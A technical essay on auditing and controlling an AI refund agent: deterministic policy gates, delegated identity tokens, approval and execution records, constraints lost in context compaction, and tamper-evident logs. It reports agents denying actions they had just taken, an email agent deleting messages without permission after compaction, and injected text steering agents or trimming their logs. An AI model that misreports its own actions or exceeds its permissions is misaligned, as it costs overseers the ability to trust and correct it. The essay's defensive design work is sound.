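Some designs use a second model without giving it the final decision, for example by having it write the rules. In Tiffany and colleagues' design, a model drafts a policy for each task before the agent starts, and ordinary code enforces it. The drafting model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so injected text in an email can't reach it. In their tests, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without restrictions. The policies ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62 to 85%, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools did.

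Mellafe Zuvic rejects this approach and says a model should not write any part of a policy, even in advance. This seems too strict for an assistant that has to handle any request, because nobody could write all the rules beforehand, but it is good advice for the shop. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy, but the shop's users are customers who want money, and they would be partly writing the policy if a model drafted it from their requests. G1 is also short enough for an employee to write.

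Another option is to have the model review only the calls that fixed rules have flagged. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) does this so that most checks are fast and use little compute. The model can then clear false alarms, but it cannot catch harmful calls that the rules miss.

For R2, the most promising design has a model extract facts from the text and leaves the decision to fixed rules. Shah and Kathrotia name MetaPermit and IntentCap as examples. Before a reply goes out, the model would record on a short form whether the message promises free postage, whether it promises a date, and which words contain each promise. Ordinary code would then compare the form with the refund policy and hold the reply if they conflict. The audit record would contain the form and the version of the extracting model, so an investigator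 could see whether the model misread the message or the rule was wrong.

The rule is deterministic, but the answers on the form are not, so the gate repeats the extracting model's mistakes. A customer's message may also influence the extracting model if it reads the whole conversation. Suppose the gate has the error rates from the grading example, catching 90% of bad promises and flagging 2% of good replies. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations contain a bad promise, the gate will hold 90 of those 100 and 198 harmless ones. Employees would need to read 288 held conversations every day, and ten bad promises would still reach customers.

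## Identity, delegation and approval

Once G1 allows the 240-euro refund, the harness logs in to the payment system and sends the money. The payment system's own log identifies the sender only by the account that the harness used. If the refund agent, a nightly batch job and an older voucher agent all share an account called `refunds-service`, the log can't show which of them sent the money. If the agent uses the login of Lena Janssens, the employee who approves large refunds, the log attributes the agent's payment to her.

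NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, reports that people commonly give agents their own credentials. The post warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone took an action even if they deny it. An employee whose agent made a bad payment could truthfully blame the agent, but an employee who made the payment herself could falsely claim the same thing.

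### A token with two names

The agent needs its own identity and credentials, and its requests to the payment system must also identify Janssens as the person it is acting for. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service, has supported this since 2020. The method uses access tokens, short signed texts that a program presents instead of a password (unrelated to the tokens a model reads and writes).

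In OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693, the harness sends an authorisation server one token for Janssens and one for the agent. The server checks both and issues a new token for the payment system. Its main contents could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "l.janssens",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "refund"
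}
```

The first line identifies the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority an action is taken. The second line, the actor claim, identifies whoever is acting for the principal. The standard makes this claim optional, but the shop should require it, because the payment system would treat a token without one as if Janssens herself had sent it. The payment system also has to write both names to its log.

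The refund for an 80-euro kettle needs no approval, so the principal is the shop. The customer asked for the refund, but she isn't the principal because she has no authority over the shop's money.

Standards bodies are still working out how to apply such tools to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies how to link an agent's identity to a person's approval, and whether the identity should be permanent or last for one task. They work at NIST, whose National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans to demonstrate the answers with commercial products. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments.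 (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".)

The project will at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help the shop recognise a shopping agent that a customer sends. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST also reports that many identity vendors are building registries and delegation tools for agents. An IETF draft called Transaction Tokens proposes tokens that would carry the details of an authorisation through a whole chain of calls and narrow that authorisation along the way.

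### From the user to the tool

If the shop moves payments to a sub-agent (a second agent that the refund agent calls), each participant has to pass on what it received and add its own part.

| Step | What must be passed on | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Janssens to refund agent | Her identity, the approval's number, the order and the amount | Whose authority the agent had |
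| Refund agent to payment sub-agent | All of this, plus the refund agent's identity, the task, the sources of its content and the permission it hands over | Who started the task and why |
| Sub-agent to payment tool | All of this, plus the sub-agent's identity and the exact arguments | Which agent made the payment |
| Payment tool back up the chain | The payment number and the result | Which bank entry belongs to the approval |

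Token exchange can record the agents by nesting actor claims, with the current actor outermost. Under the standard, the inner names are for information only, so the payment system must not use them to decide whether to allow a call.

Nian and colleagues describe a log that is missing part of this chain. It records a sub-agent's call to an outside service, but not which agent assigned the task or that the system had selected a third-party skill during the run. They propose measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and the average length of the part the investigator can recover.

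Each permission in the delegation chain should be no broader than the one before it. If the sub-agent could pay 5,000 euros on any order, a customer's message that misled the refund agent could cost the shop far more than Janssens had approved. Ordinary code can check this rule, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend.

That check isn't enough to enforce limits on quantities. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two sub-agents, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two items. The system therefore has to reserve each sub-agent's share of the limit before it checks the next request, as version 4 of G1 does with refunds.

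### The approval record

G1 can look up an approval only if the shop stores it as data. A chat message in which Janssens writes "fine" doesn't identify the payment. A usable record could look like this:

```
Approval: a-5519
Approver: L. Janssens
Action: issue_refund(order 7310, 240.00 EUR)
Shown: approval screen, version 3, text hash 77c0
Decided: 12 October 2026, 10:41:07
Valid until: 12 October 2026, 11:11:07
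Executions allowed: 1
Executions used: 0
```

The action line contains the full arguments, so the approval doesn't cover a different order or a larger amount. The "shown" line matters if Janssens later disputes what she agreed to. If the screen had asked only "Refund for damaged item?", she would not have specifically approved 240 euros. Code should fill in the screen from the actual tool call, because a model's summary could omit the amount or get it wrong.

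An audit trail has to record the execution of an action as well as its approval, because an approved action may not be carried out. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested what happens when an agent built with Google's ADK 2.14.0 framework asks for two approvals at once. When the user approved both in one reply, the framework carried out only one of the two actions, in all three tasks and with all three models. When the user approved them in separate replies, it carried out both.

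### One approval, several payments

The opposite failure costs money. If the payment system pays out the 240 euros but its confirmation never reaches the harness, the model has no record that the payment succeeded and may propose the refund again.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, running each combination three times. The models repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of the 10,152 runs.

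| What went wrong | Share of runs with a repeated call |
|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The figures show that a company can't rely on the model to avoid paying twice. They don't measure how often companies do so, because these were proposals in a test harness that created the uncertainty on purpose.

Single-use tokens don't solve the problem, because a system that tracks only used tokens will issue a new one for the repeated request. The idempotency key from the payment step may not help either, because the system would treat a new proposal from the model as a new payment and give it a new key.

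The remedy is to count executions in a database outside the prompt, where neither a crash nor a shortened history can erase them. In the design that Xu and colleagues tested, a payment goes through these steps:

1. The harness looks up the approval. A repeated request leads to the existing record and never creates a second one.
2. It marks one execution as "prepared", in a single step that only one request can win.
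3. It sends the payment with a key derived from the approval record.
4. When a receipt with the same key arrives, it marks the execution as "committed". If no receipt arrives, it tries again with the same key.

A sub-agent works under the same approval and uses up part of the same count. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 trials and found no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service recognised repeated keys. Duplicates occurred when the service ignored the keys. The steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average. An ordinary server-side ledger gave the same protection as the paper's signed format, so the shop needs little more than a database table.

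Version 3 of G1 would allow the second payment of 240 euros because it would find a valid approval, while version 4 would block it because the total would exceed the price of the machine. But even version 4 fails if the harness treats the payment as failed after a timeout and releases the reserved amount.

The execution count also depends on recognising that two calls would do the same thing. In one test by Xu and colleagues, 13.9% of equivalent calls went undetected. Adding rules for each tool cut the figure to 0.9%. Such rules are easy to write for a refund tool, but *Agent Mesh* (2026) points out that idempotency keys normally rely on a list of operations that developers wrote in advance, while an agent makes up many of its operations as it runs. When an agent clicks through a payment website in a browser, the shop has no obvious place to attach the key.

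An approval may also lapse while the agent is down. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) distinguish between permission to send an action, evidence that it took effect and permission to settle an uncertain result. If Janssens withdraws her approval during a crash, the harness mustn't send a new payment, but it still has to find out whether the old one went through. The researchers tested 168 combinations of failure timing, provider guarantees and recovery policy on both LangGraph and Temporal, and each combination had the same outcome on both platforms. This suggests that the recovery policy and the provider's guarantees matter more than the choice between those platforms. Both researchers work for Arya.ai, which develops a platform for running agents.

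### What an approval proves

Even a perfect record proves only that someone using Janssens's login approved a certain screen at a certain time, not that she read it. A NIST post warns of consent fatigue, in which frequent requests train people to click "allow" so that the work can continue. It compares this to attacks that send login prompts until the victim accepts one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no measurement of how carefully people read agents' requests. The closest evidence so far is indirect. He and colleagues found a rise in silent approvals among busier code reviewers, but reviewers who approve silently may still have read carefully.

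The usual response to frequent approval requests is to make fewer of them and choose them more carefully. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions in advance. This reduces interruptions, but the person approves the later steps before anyone knows their exact arguments.

Better selection also makes each request more likely to involve a real problem. In the earlier example of a gate for R2, nearly one in three held conversations contains a bad promise, compared with one in 100 of all conversations. A reviewer who regularly finds problems probably has more reason to keep looking, though this calculation can't show that she will.

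The shop could test its approvers by planting requests that they should refuse, such as a refund for a machine the customer never bought, while making sure that no money can be paid out. If employees refuse all 60 planted requests, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on how often they would miss requests of that kind. The shop can also easily record how long each screen was open, though a slow decision may only mean that the employee was away from the screen.

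### Cause and responsibility

Suppose the coffee machine was never broken. The records may show that the agent proposed the refund, that G1 held it and that Janssens approved it after four seconds. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish this technical attribution from deciding who is legally or organisationally responsible. Whether Janssens, her manager, the shop or the model's provider should bear the loss depends on law, contracts and what each could have known.

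Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that beyond a certain level of autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility fairly at all. In their model, everyone involved, including the AI agents, gets a share of responsibility for an outcome. The shares must meet four requirements:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
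- At least one share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The paper defines an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. It argues that in a feedback loop of n people and AI agents, where Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent, no participant can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. Nobody outside the loop affects those outcomes, so the shares of responsibility for them add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever Λ is above 1 − 1/n.

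For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. At Λ = 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The paper concludes that audits can't close this gap unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

The arithmetic is correct but rests on weak premises. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the contradiction does not depend on the minimum share, so only three requirements conflict. The most doubtful of these is the limit on foresight, because it treats a share of blame as a probability. Suppose an employee working without AI skips a check, knowing that this causes a wrong payment one time in 100, and this time it does. Under this limit, her share can be at most 1%, and nobody else caused the error, so 99% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The requirements therefore conflict even without an autonomous agent or a loop.

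This also undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. The proof requires everyone's foresight to add up to at least 1, which the paper assumes without proof. The limit of 1 − Λ looks wrong for likely outcomes too. If a loop produces the same result nine times out of ten, anyone who knows its history can foresee that result with probability 0.9, however independent the agents are.

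None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold until the researchers raise the agents' autonomy. The 3,000 systems in their experiments are synthetic, and they state that the experiments check the model's consistency and don't show that it fits real deployments.

The theorem also covers only responsibility that people divide into individual shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that courts can hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that can't be divided, and accept that the contradiction disappears if a group as a whole can be responsible. Their conclusion about audits concerns the division of blame, and a log of who proposed, approved and paid the 240 euros would be equally accurate above and below the threshold.

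## What to record for each action

People have to decide who should bear the loss on a coffee machine that was never broken, and they need a record detailed enough to support their arguments. Nian and colleagues determine what the record needs by starting from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. A complete verdict identifies the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from later changes. Each part requires the record to have a different property.

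| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | How the shop's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It shows a call to the refund tool but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | It shows the payment but not the refusal just before it |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a rule | It lacks the approval that R1 requires |
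| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It identifies the payment sub-agent but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | An employee could have edited an entry without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability with two numbers, because a log can contain every action and still lack the details needed to reconstruct it. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions. If an investigator needs five fields to reconstruct a refund, and the log records every refund but only includes the time and the name of the tool, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 40%.

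Lifecycle coverage is harder to measure. If the log contains no approval for the refund of an 80-euro kettle, either the refund didn't need approval or the harness failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase but leave the measurement problem open. The shop can avoid some of the ambiguity by having the gate write "approval: not required" instead of leaving the field empty.

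The five dimensions make a good checklist but are less useful as a score, because Nian and colleagues don't say how high each number should be and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### When one field is missing

By definition, a rule is decidable only if the log contains every field the rule needs about the relevant steps, so one missing field can make the rule undecidable.

For R1, F includes the approver's name and the time of the approval. Suppose that each year the shop pays 2,000 refunds of more than 200 euros, and employees approve them in a separate program that keeps no log. Nobody can then tell whether any of those refunds complied with R1, and recording more details about the conversations would not help.

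The same gap affects every other rule that mentions approvals, such as a rule that approvals lapse after 30 minutes or that nobody may approve their own refund. If five of the shop's eight structural policies need the approval, leaving it out means the shop can check only three of the eight (37.5%) instead of all of them.

The proposition is too coarse for practical use because it treats the log as a whole. If every refund on a given day was below 200 euros, the amounts alone show that the shop complied with R1, but R1 would still count as undecidable if the log had no approver field. The proposition also no longer applies once the log contains a single complete approval, even if the other 1,999 are missing. The shop should therefore check the required fields for each payment.

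If a field wasn't recorded and left no other trace, it can't be reconstructed later. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover one kind of missing information, which agent wrote which part of a text. Each agent's model leaves a faint statistical signal in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of the tokens correctly. It requires control over how the model picks its words, which a company that rents its model doesn't have, and it can't recover an approval that nobody stored.

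### A full record of one refund

Here is what the shop could record about the 240-euro refund that Lena Janssens approved on 12 October:

```
Action:            act-90417
Run:               conversation c-1046, step 6
Agent:             refund-agent
Principal:         L. Janssens, through approval a-5519
Release manifest:  9c41
Tool call:         issue_refund(order 7310, 240.00 EUR)
Sources:           order number and amount from order lookup act-90415
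Model input:       stored text t-1046-6, hash 41ae
Requirement, rule: R1, version 1; G1, version 3

10:40:58.204  proposed   amount written as "240,-"
10:40:58.206  refused    gate: amount is not a number
10:41:03.117  proposed   240.00
10:41:03.125  held       gate: above 200.00, no approval found
10:41:07.000  approved   a-5519
10:41:07.012  allowed    gate: a-5519 is valid and unused
10:41:07.020  sent       attempt 1, key a-5519-1
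10:41:37.020  unknown    no reply after 30 seconds
10:41:37.540  sent       attempt 2, key a-5519-1
10:41:38.212  confirmed  payment p-66102, 240.00 EUR, original card
```

The upper part describes the action, and the lower part lists its events in order.

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Action | To find everything about this refund, including entries in other systems |
| Run | To see where the refund came in the conversation |
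| Agent and principal | To know who acted and on whose authority |
| Release manifest | To look up the model, prompt and rules that were live |
| Tool call | To see the exact arguments that the gate checked |
| Sources | To see whether an argument came from the shop's database or from a customer |
| Model input | To read what the model had in front of it when it proposed the refund |
| Requirement and rule | To connect the payment to R1 and rerun the decision |

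The two proposals and the refusal show that the agent corrected a badly written amount and did not try to get around the limit.

Only the "confirmed" event shows that money moved. It comes from the payment system's receipt and includes the amount paid, which could differ from the amount requested. After the timeout, the status should be "unknown" until a receipt arrives or somebody checks with the payment company.

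The harness adds a line for each event and never changes an earlier one, so a search for act-90417 returns the full record of that refund. It writes each "sent" line before contacting the payment system, because if it wrote the line afterwards, a crash in between could leave a payment with no record. If the harness can't write the line, it shouldn't send the payment.

The agent's reply to the customer is an action too and needs its own record, so that people can check it against R2.

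### Why the model must not write it

If the prompt tells the model to "log every refund you issue", the log will contain the model's account of events. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every record instead, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents often denied actions they had just taken, even without an attacker. An attacker might also plant a line in a customer's message that persuades the model to leave an entry out.

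The harness and the gate also have more direct access to the facts. The gate can record which approval it found, and the harness can record when it sent the payment and what response it received. The shop can still store the model's stated reason for the refund, as long as the record marks it as model output.

The log also has to be stored where the agent can't modify it. An agent that can run commands or edit files could otherwise change its own records, perhaps while clearing space on a full disk. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep both the log and the active approvals in such a store. An attacker may still steer the agent towards a route that the harness doesn't record, or flood the log with events. The first risk is small for an agent with a single refund tool and larger for one with a web browser.

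### One identifier across several logs

At least three systems take part in the refund, and each keeps its own log with its own numbering. The harness creates the action identifier before the first attempt and sends it with the request.

| Log | Its own number | Shared identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Conversation c-1046, step 6 | act-90417 |
| Refund tool | Request r-3381 | act-90417 |
| Payment system | Payment p-66102 | act-90417, as the shop's reference |

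An investigator who starts from payment p-66102 can now find the gate's decision and the conversation. Without the shared identifier, she would have to match entries by time and amount, which fails if two customers each get 80 euros back within the same second, or if one system's clock is a few seconds off. If the payment company has no field for the shop's reference, the harness can still store the payment number from the receipt. Payments whose receipts got lost would then have no link, and they are the most likely to need investigating.

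The idempotency key can't take the place of the action identifier, because proposals that the gate refused never had a key.

### OpenTelemetry and the Agent Audit Trail draft

The shop can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and attributes. The spans of one request share an identifier and form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, the conventions also cover the Model Context Protocol and how to pass the shared identifier from the agent to a tool's server.

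These conventions are not final, and the project labels them "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that status in May, and TrueFoundry still reported it in August, after the project had moved the conventions to their own repository.

According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's AI conventions changed in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the new name would miss older entries. OpenTelemetry also says existing software should not switch to newer versions by default, so two programs in one company may use different names at the same time. An audit record should therefore include the version of its format.

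The default settings are a bigger problem for R2. Prompts and replies often contain personal data, so the conventions leave them out unless the operator chooses to record them, according to OpenObserve, another vendor. By default, the shop would know how long each reply took but not what promises it contained.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format meant for auditors. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document at the IETF and not a standard, written by one person at CyberSecAI. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

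The draft requires every record to show whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. A denial must be recorded before the action could have run, because one logged afterwards doesn't show that anything stopped it. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, each payment needs one record of the decision beforehand and another of the result. The draft lets an agent write its own records only at the two lowest of its five trust levels. At the three higher levels, it recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write them.

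| | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Monitoring and debugging | Evidence for auditors and regulators |
| Text of messages | Only if the operator switches it on | Only a hash |
| Human approval | No lasting approval record | Optional field for human intervention |
| Constraints lost in compaction | Not covered | No event type for compaction |

The draft's records alone are not enough to decide R1. To protect privacy, they contain a hash of a tool call's arguments instead of the arguments, so the refund's amount is missing. The draft also recommends recording a pseudonym or a role for the person who intervened, but R1 requires a named employee. By the reasoning of Nian and colleagues, either omission alone would make the rule undecidable. The draft allows operators to keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier, and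 the shop would need that system to check R1.

The draft's example has a similar gap. An agent transfers 500 pounds, and the amount appears only in an optional field for estimated cost. The trail records the transfer as a success and then closes the session, but it includes no response or payment number from the payment service. An auditor would have only the recorded success as evidence that the money arrived.

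### What tool calls leave out

Suppose a customer reports a broken machine but asks the agent not to refund anything until her insurer has replied. After a long conversation about repairs, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary that leaves out her request, and the agent issues the refund. The amount is right and Janssens has approved it, so the log of tool calls shows no sign of the mistake, which happened when the harness summarized the history.

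Shah and Kathrotia call such a step a state transfer. In their model, an agent's information is stored in four places: the model's current input, the full history of the run, long-term memory and the outside world. The harness moves information between these places or to another agent in eight ways, each of which can go wrong.

| Transfer | Possible fault in the refund agent | What to record |
|---|---|---|
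| Observation | A customer's message contains planted instructions | Source, trust label and hash of each piece of text |
| Context assembly | The prompt includes last year's refund policy | Hashes of the instructions, tool descriptions and memories loaded |
| Compaction | The summary leaves out "wait for my insurer" | Constraints and identifiers kept or lost, and where to find the full text |
| Memory write | The harness stores a customer's claim as a fact | Source of the note, who wrote it and any check |
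| Consolidation | "She says she gets free postage" becomes "she gets free postage" | Which notes the harness merged and how much authority each had |
| Action | The agent repeats a payment | Arguments, approval, number of executions and time |
| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier state, but the payment stands | Which states the harness restored and which effects remain |
| Delegation | A sub-agent gets the order but not the spending limit | Task, sources and permissions passed on, and the result |

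Consolidation merges older notes in long-term memory. The postage example is a case of what Shah and Kathrotia call authority collapse, where a memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. They cite a study that found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each note stopped the unauthorised actions that had resulted from authority collapse. For the shop, this directly threatens R2, since a promise could start as a customer's own claim.

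A rollback can also be incomplete without any sign in the tool logs. To save time, a model server may keep its calculations for text it has already processed. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, text from an abandoned attempt still affected a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained it. A team that rents its model can't inspect these stored calculations. Shah and Kathrotia recommend noting in the record that the calculations were hidden and resending the prompt without relying on them.

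### Testing the wider record

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness component that writes one record for every transfer, and they tested it on 240 synthetic runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained faults from six families, including planted instructions, constraints lost in compaction and approvals reused after a rollback. They measured how many faulty runs they could detect with each type of record, and how often they could trace the fault to the exact step where it began.

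| Type of record | Faulty runs found | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans held no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked suspicious and caused many false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues had the same problem with the AgentDojo recordings.

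The gap between the first two rows and the last two is weak evidence about real systems. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, and the faults match the transfers that their records cover. The other two formats lacked the necessary fields by construction. For example, a log that omits memory writes can't reveal a bad one, whatever software produced it. The shop could add the missing fields to OpenTelemetry spans, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest. They acknowledge that their component still needs tests with live models in production.

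Shah and Kathrotia's comparisons within their own format are more informative. Fixed checks, such as matching order numbers before and after a summary, missed only the cases where a summary lost a constraint but kept every identifier, which need a model to compare meanings. When they removed the fields recording the sources of each piece of text, the share of faulty steps they could identify fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval counts and the links between saved states reduced it to 65.0%. If the shop can add only one thing to its tool log, the sources of each piece of text look like the best choice, although the ranking depends on which faults the test contained.

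Keeping these records takes little time or storage. Seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each, and compaction took 81.6. The average record was 524 bytes. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations involved 30 transfers, the records would take up about 157 megabytes a day, or 57 gigabytes a year. The storage figures exclude the full texts, which the records only point to, and the time figures exclude any check that calls a model.

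### Constraints lost in summaries

An experiment with an email agent is similar to the insurer example. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its context was compacted. Afterwards, a scripted message asked it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

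The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where the constraint was missing (37%). The difference is large, although the sessions were not 100 independent trials because they came from 20 random seeds with five continuation messages each.

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and web research, and checked whether they survived compaction. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost nearly every constraint given at the start. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, kept 98% in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. Marking a constraint as important or placing it near the end of the history helped somewhat.

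The average probably overstates the loss in a refund conversation. The test histories were about 100,000 tokens long or more, and each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could easily treat an instruction from the first as out of date. With histories of 10,000 tokens, the better methods kept about 90% of the constraints in the tool-use setting. But the problem also appeared in real coding sessions, where the constraints came from the original task descriptions and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

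Keeping the constraints separate from the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a list and attach the list to every summary. This kept 90 to 95% of the constraints. The model then chose the permitted option on between 93.4 and 96.3% of test questions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing because each question had two options. Asking the summariser to look for constraints helped less, and on chats it still kept under 40% of them.

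A gate is still needed when an instruction is pinned. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

For an investigator, the list has a second use, because it allows a check on each summary. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that a model compare the summary with the pinned constraints and that a fixed rule block or repair it if one is missing. The record for the insurer case could look like this:

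```
Compaction:          cmp-118, conversation c-1187
Messages replaced:   1 to 40; full text t-1187, hash 93d0
Summary prompt:      version 2
Pinned constraints:  "no refund until my insurer has replied" (message 3)
Missing in summary:  1
Checked by:          model; prompt and answer stored as k-118
Result:              summary repaired before use
```

Shah and Kathrotia would pin constraints only from trusted users, which is hard for the shop because its users are customers. If a customer writes "from now on, always include free postage", the small model could copy that into the list, and the harness would then repeat it to the agent after every summary. The shop should therefore pin only requests that restrict the agent, such as a request to wait for the insurer, and label each as the customer's words. The shop's own instructions don't need pinning if the harness adds them to every prompt.

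## Showing that the record is unaltered and complete

Storing the log out of the agent's reach protects it from the agent but not from anyone else. An intruder might delete the entries that show how she got in. The shop itself might delete the entry for an unapproved refund before a regulator asks for the log.

| Who might change the log | Defence | When the defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Append-only storage outside the agent's reach | Someone gives the agent's account too many rights |
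| An intruder | Hash chain and signatures, with copies of the latest fingerprint on another machine | The intruder controls both machines |
| The operator | Fingerprints that an outside party keeps | The outside party is not independent, or nobody compares |

Append-only storage accepts new records but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. The harness writes through an account that can only add records. But an administrator can usually switch these restrictions off. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires an auditor to trust the operator.

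### From a hash chain to a published root

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each record also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(record(i), h(i−1))

Real systems use a hash function H such as SHA-256. A toy version that is easier to check by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund amount and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Record | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
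|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 080 | 80 | 080 |
| 2 | 240 | 720 | 190 | 670 |
| 3 | 150 | 470 | 150 | 920 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from 240 to 190 euros, which puts it below the limit in R1. Record 2 now produces the fingerprint 670, but the log still contains 720, so the check fails. If they replace 720 with 670, record 3 no longer matches. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain then ends in 920 instead of 470. Anyone who wrote down 470 before the edit can tell that the log has changed.

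The toy function is too weak for real use because changing 240 to 1,240 would still produce 720. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same SHA-256 hash. Each record also needs a fixed format, as the release manifest does, and Sharif's draft prescribes one.

Recalculating a chain requires no secret, so the recorder can also sign each fingerprint with a private key. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid signature for entry 920, but if she takes over the recording machine, she gets the key and can then sign anything. Bellare and Yee addressed this problem in 1997 with forward integrity, which protects entries made before a break-in. The recorder can achieve it by regularly deriving a new key from the old one and deleting the old one, so the intruder won't find the key to last week's entries.

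Forward integrity assumes that the logger was honest until the break-in. But the shop holds its own keys, so it could keep the old ones and use them to alter earlier records. Nian and colleagues rank signed records highest of four integrity levels, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected records. However, a signature made with the shop's key offers little protection against tampering by the shop itself.

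*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logger is untrusted and must prove to auditors that its log is intact. With a plain hash chain, proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data. The paper's prototype needed 3 KB because it used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

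With four records, the tree combines fingerprints A and B into AB, and C and D into CD, and then combines AB and CD into the root. To prove that record 2 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor record 2 and the fingerprints A and CD. The auditor calculates B from the record, AB from A and B, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the root she already has, record 2 was in the log, and she has confirmed this without seeing any other customer's refund. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, are enough for a million records (2^20 is 1,048,576).

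The tree also allows a short proof that Friday's log contains all of Monday's records, unchanged and in the same order. This prevents the shop from rewriting old records between two audits. The shop could still keep two versions of the log and give each auditor a different root. Both versions would pass every check, so auditors have to compare roots with each other, or the shop has to publish one root that everyone can see. Somebody also has to audit the roots because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, whoever runs the log can change the events behind a root undetected if they know nobody will audit it.

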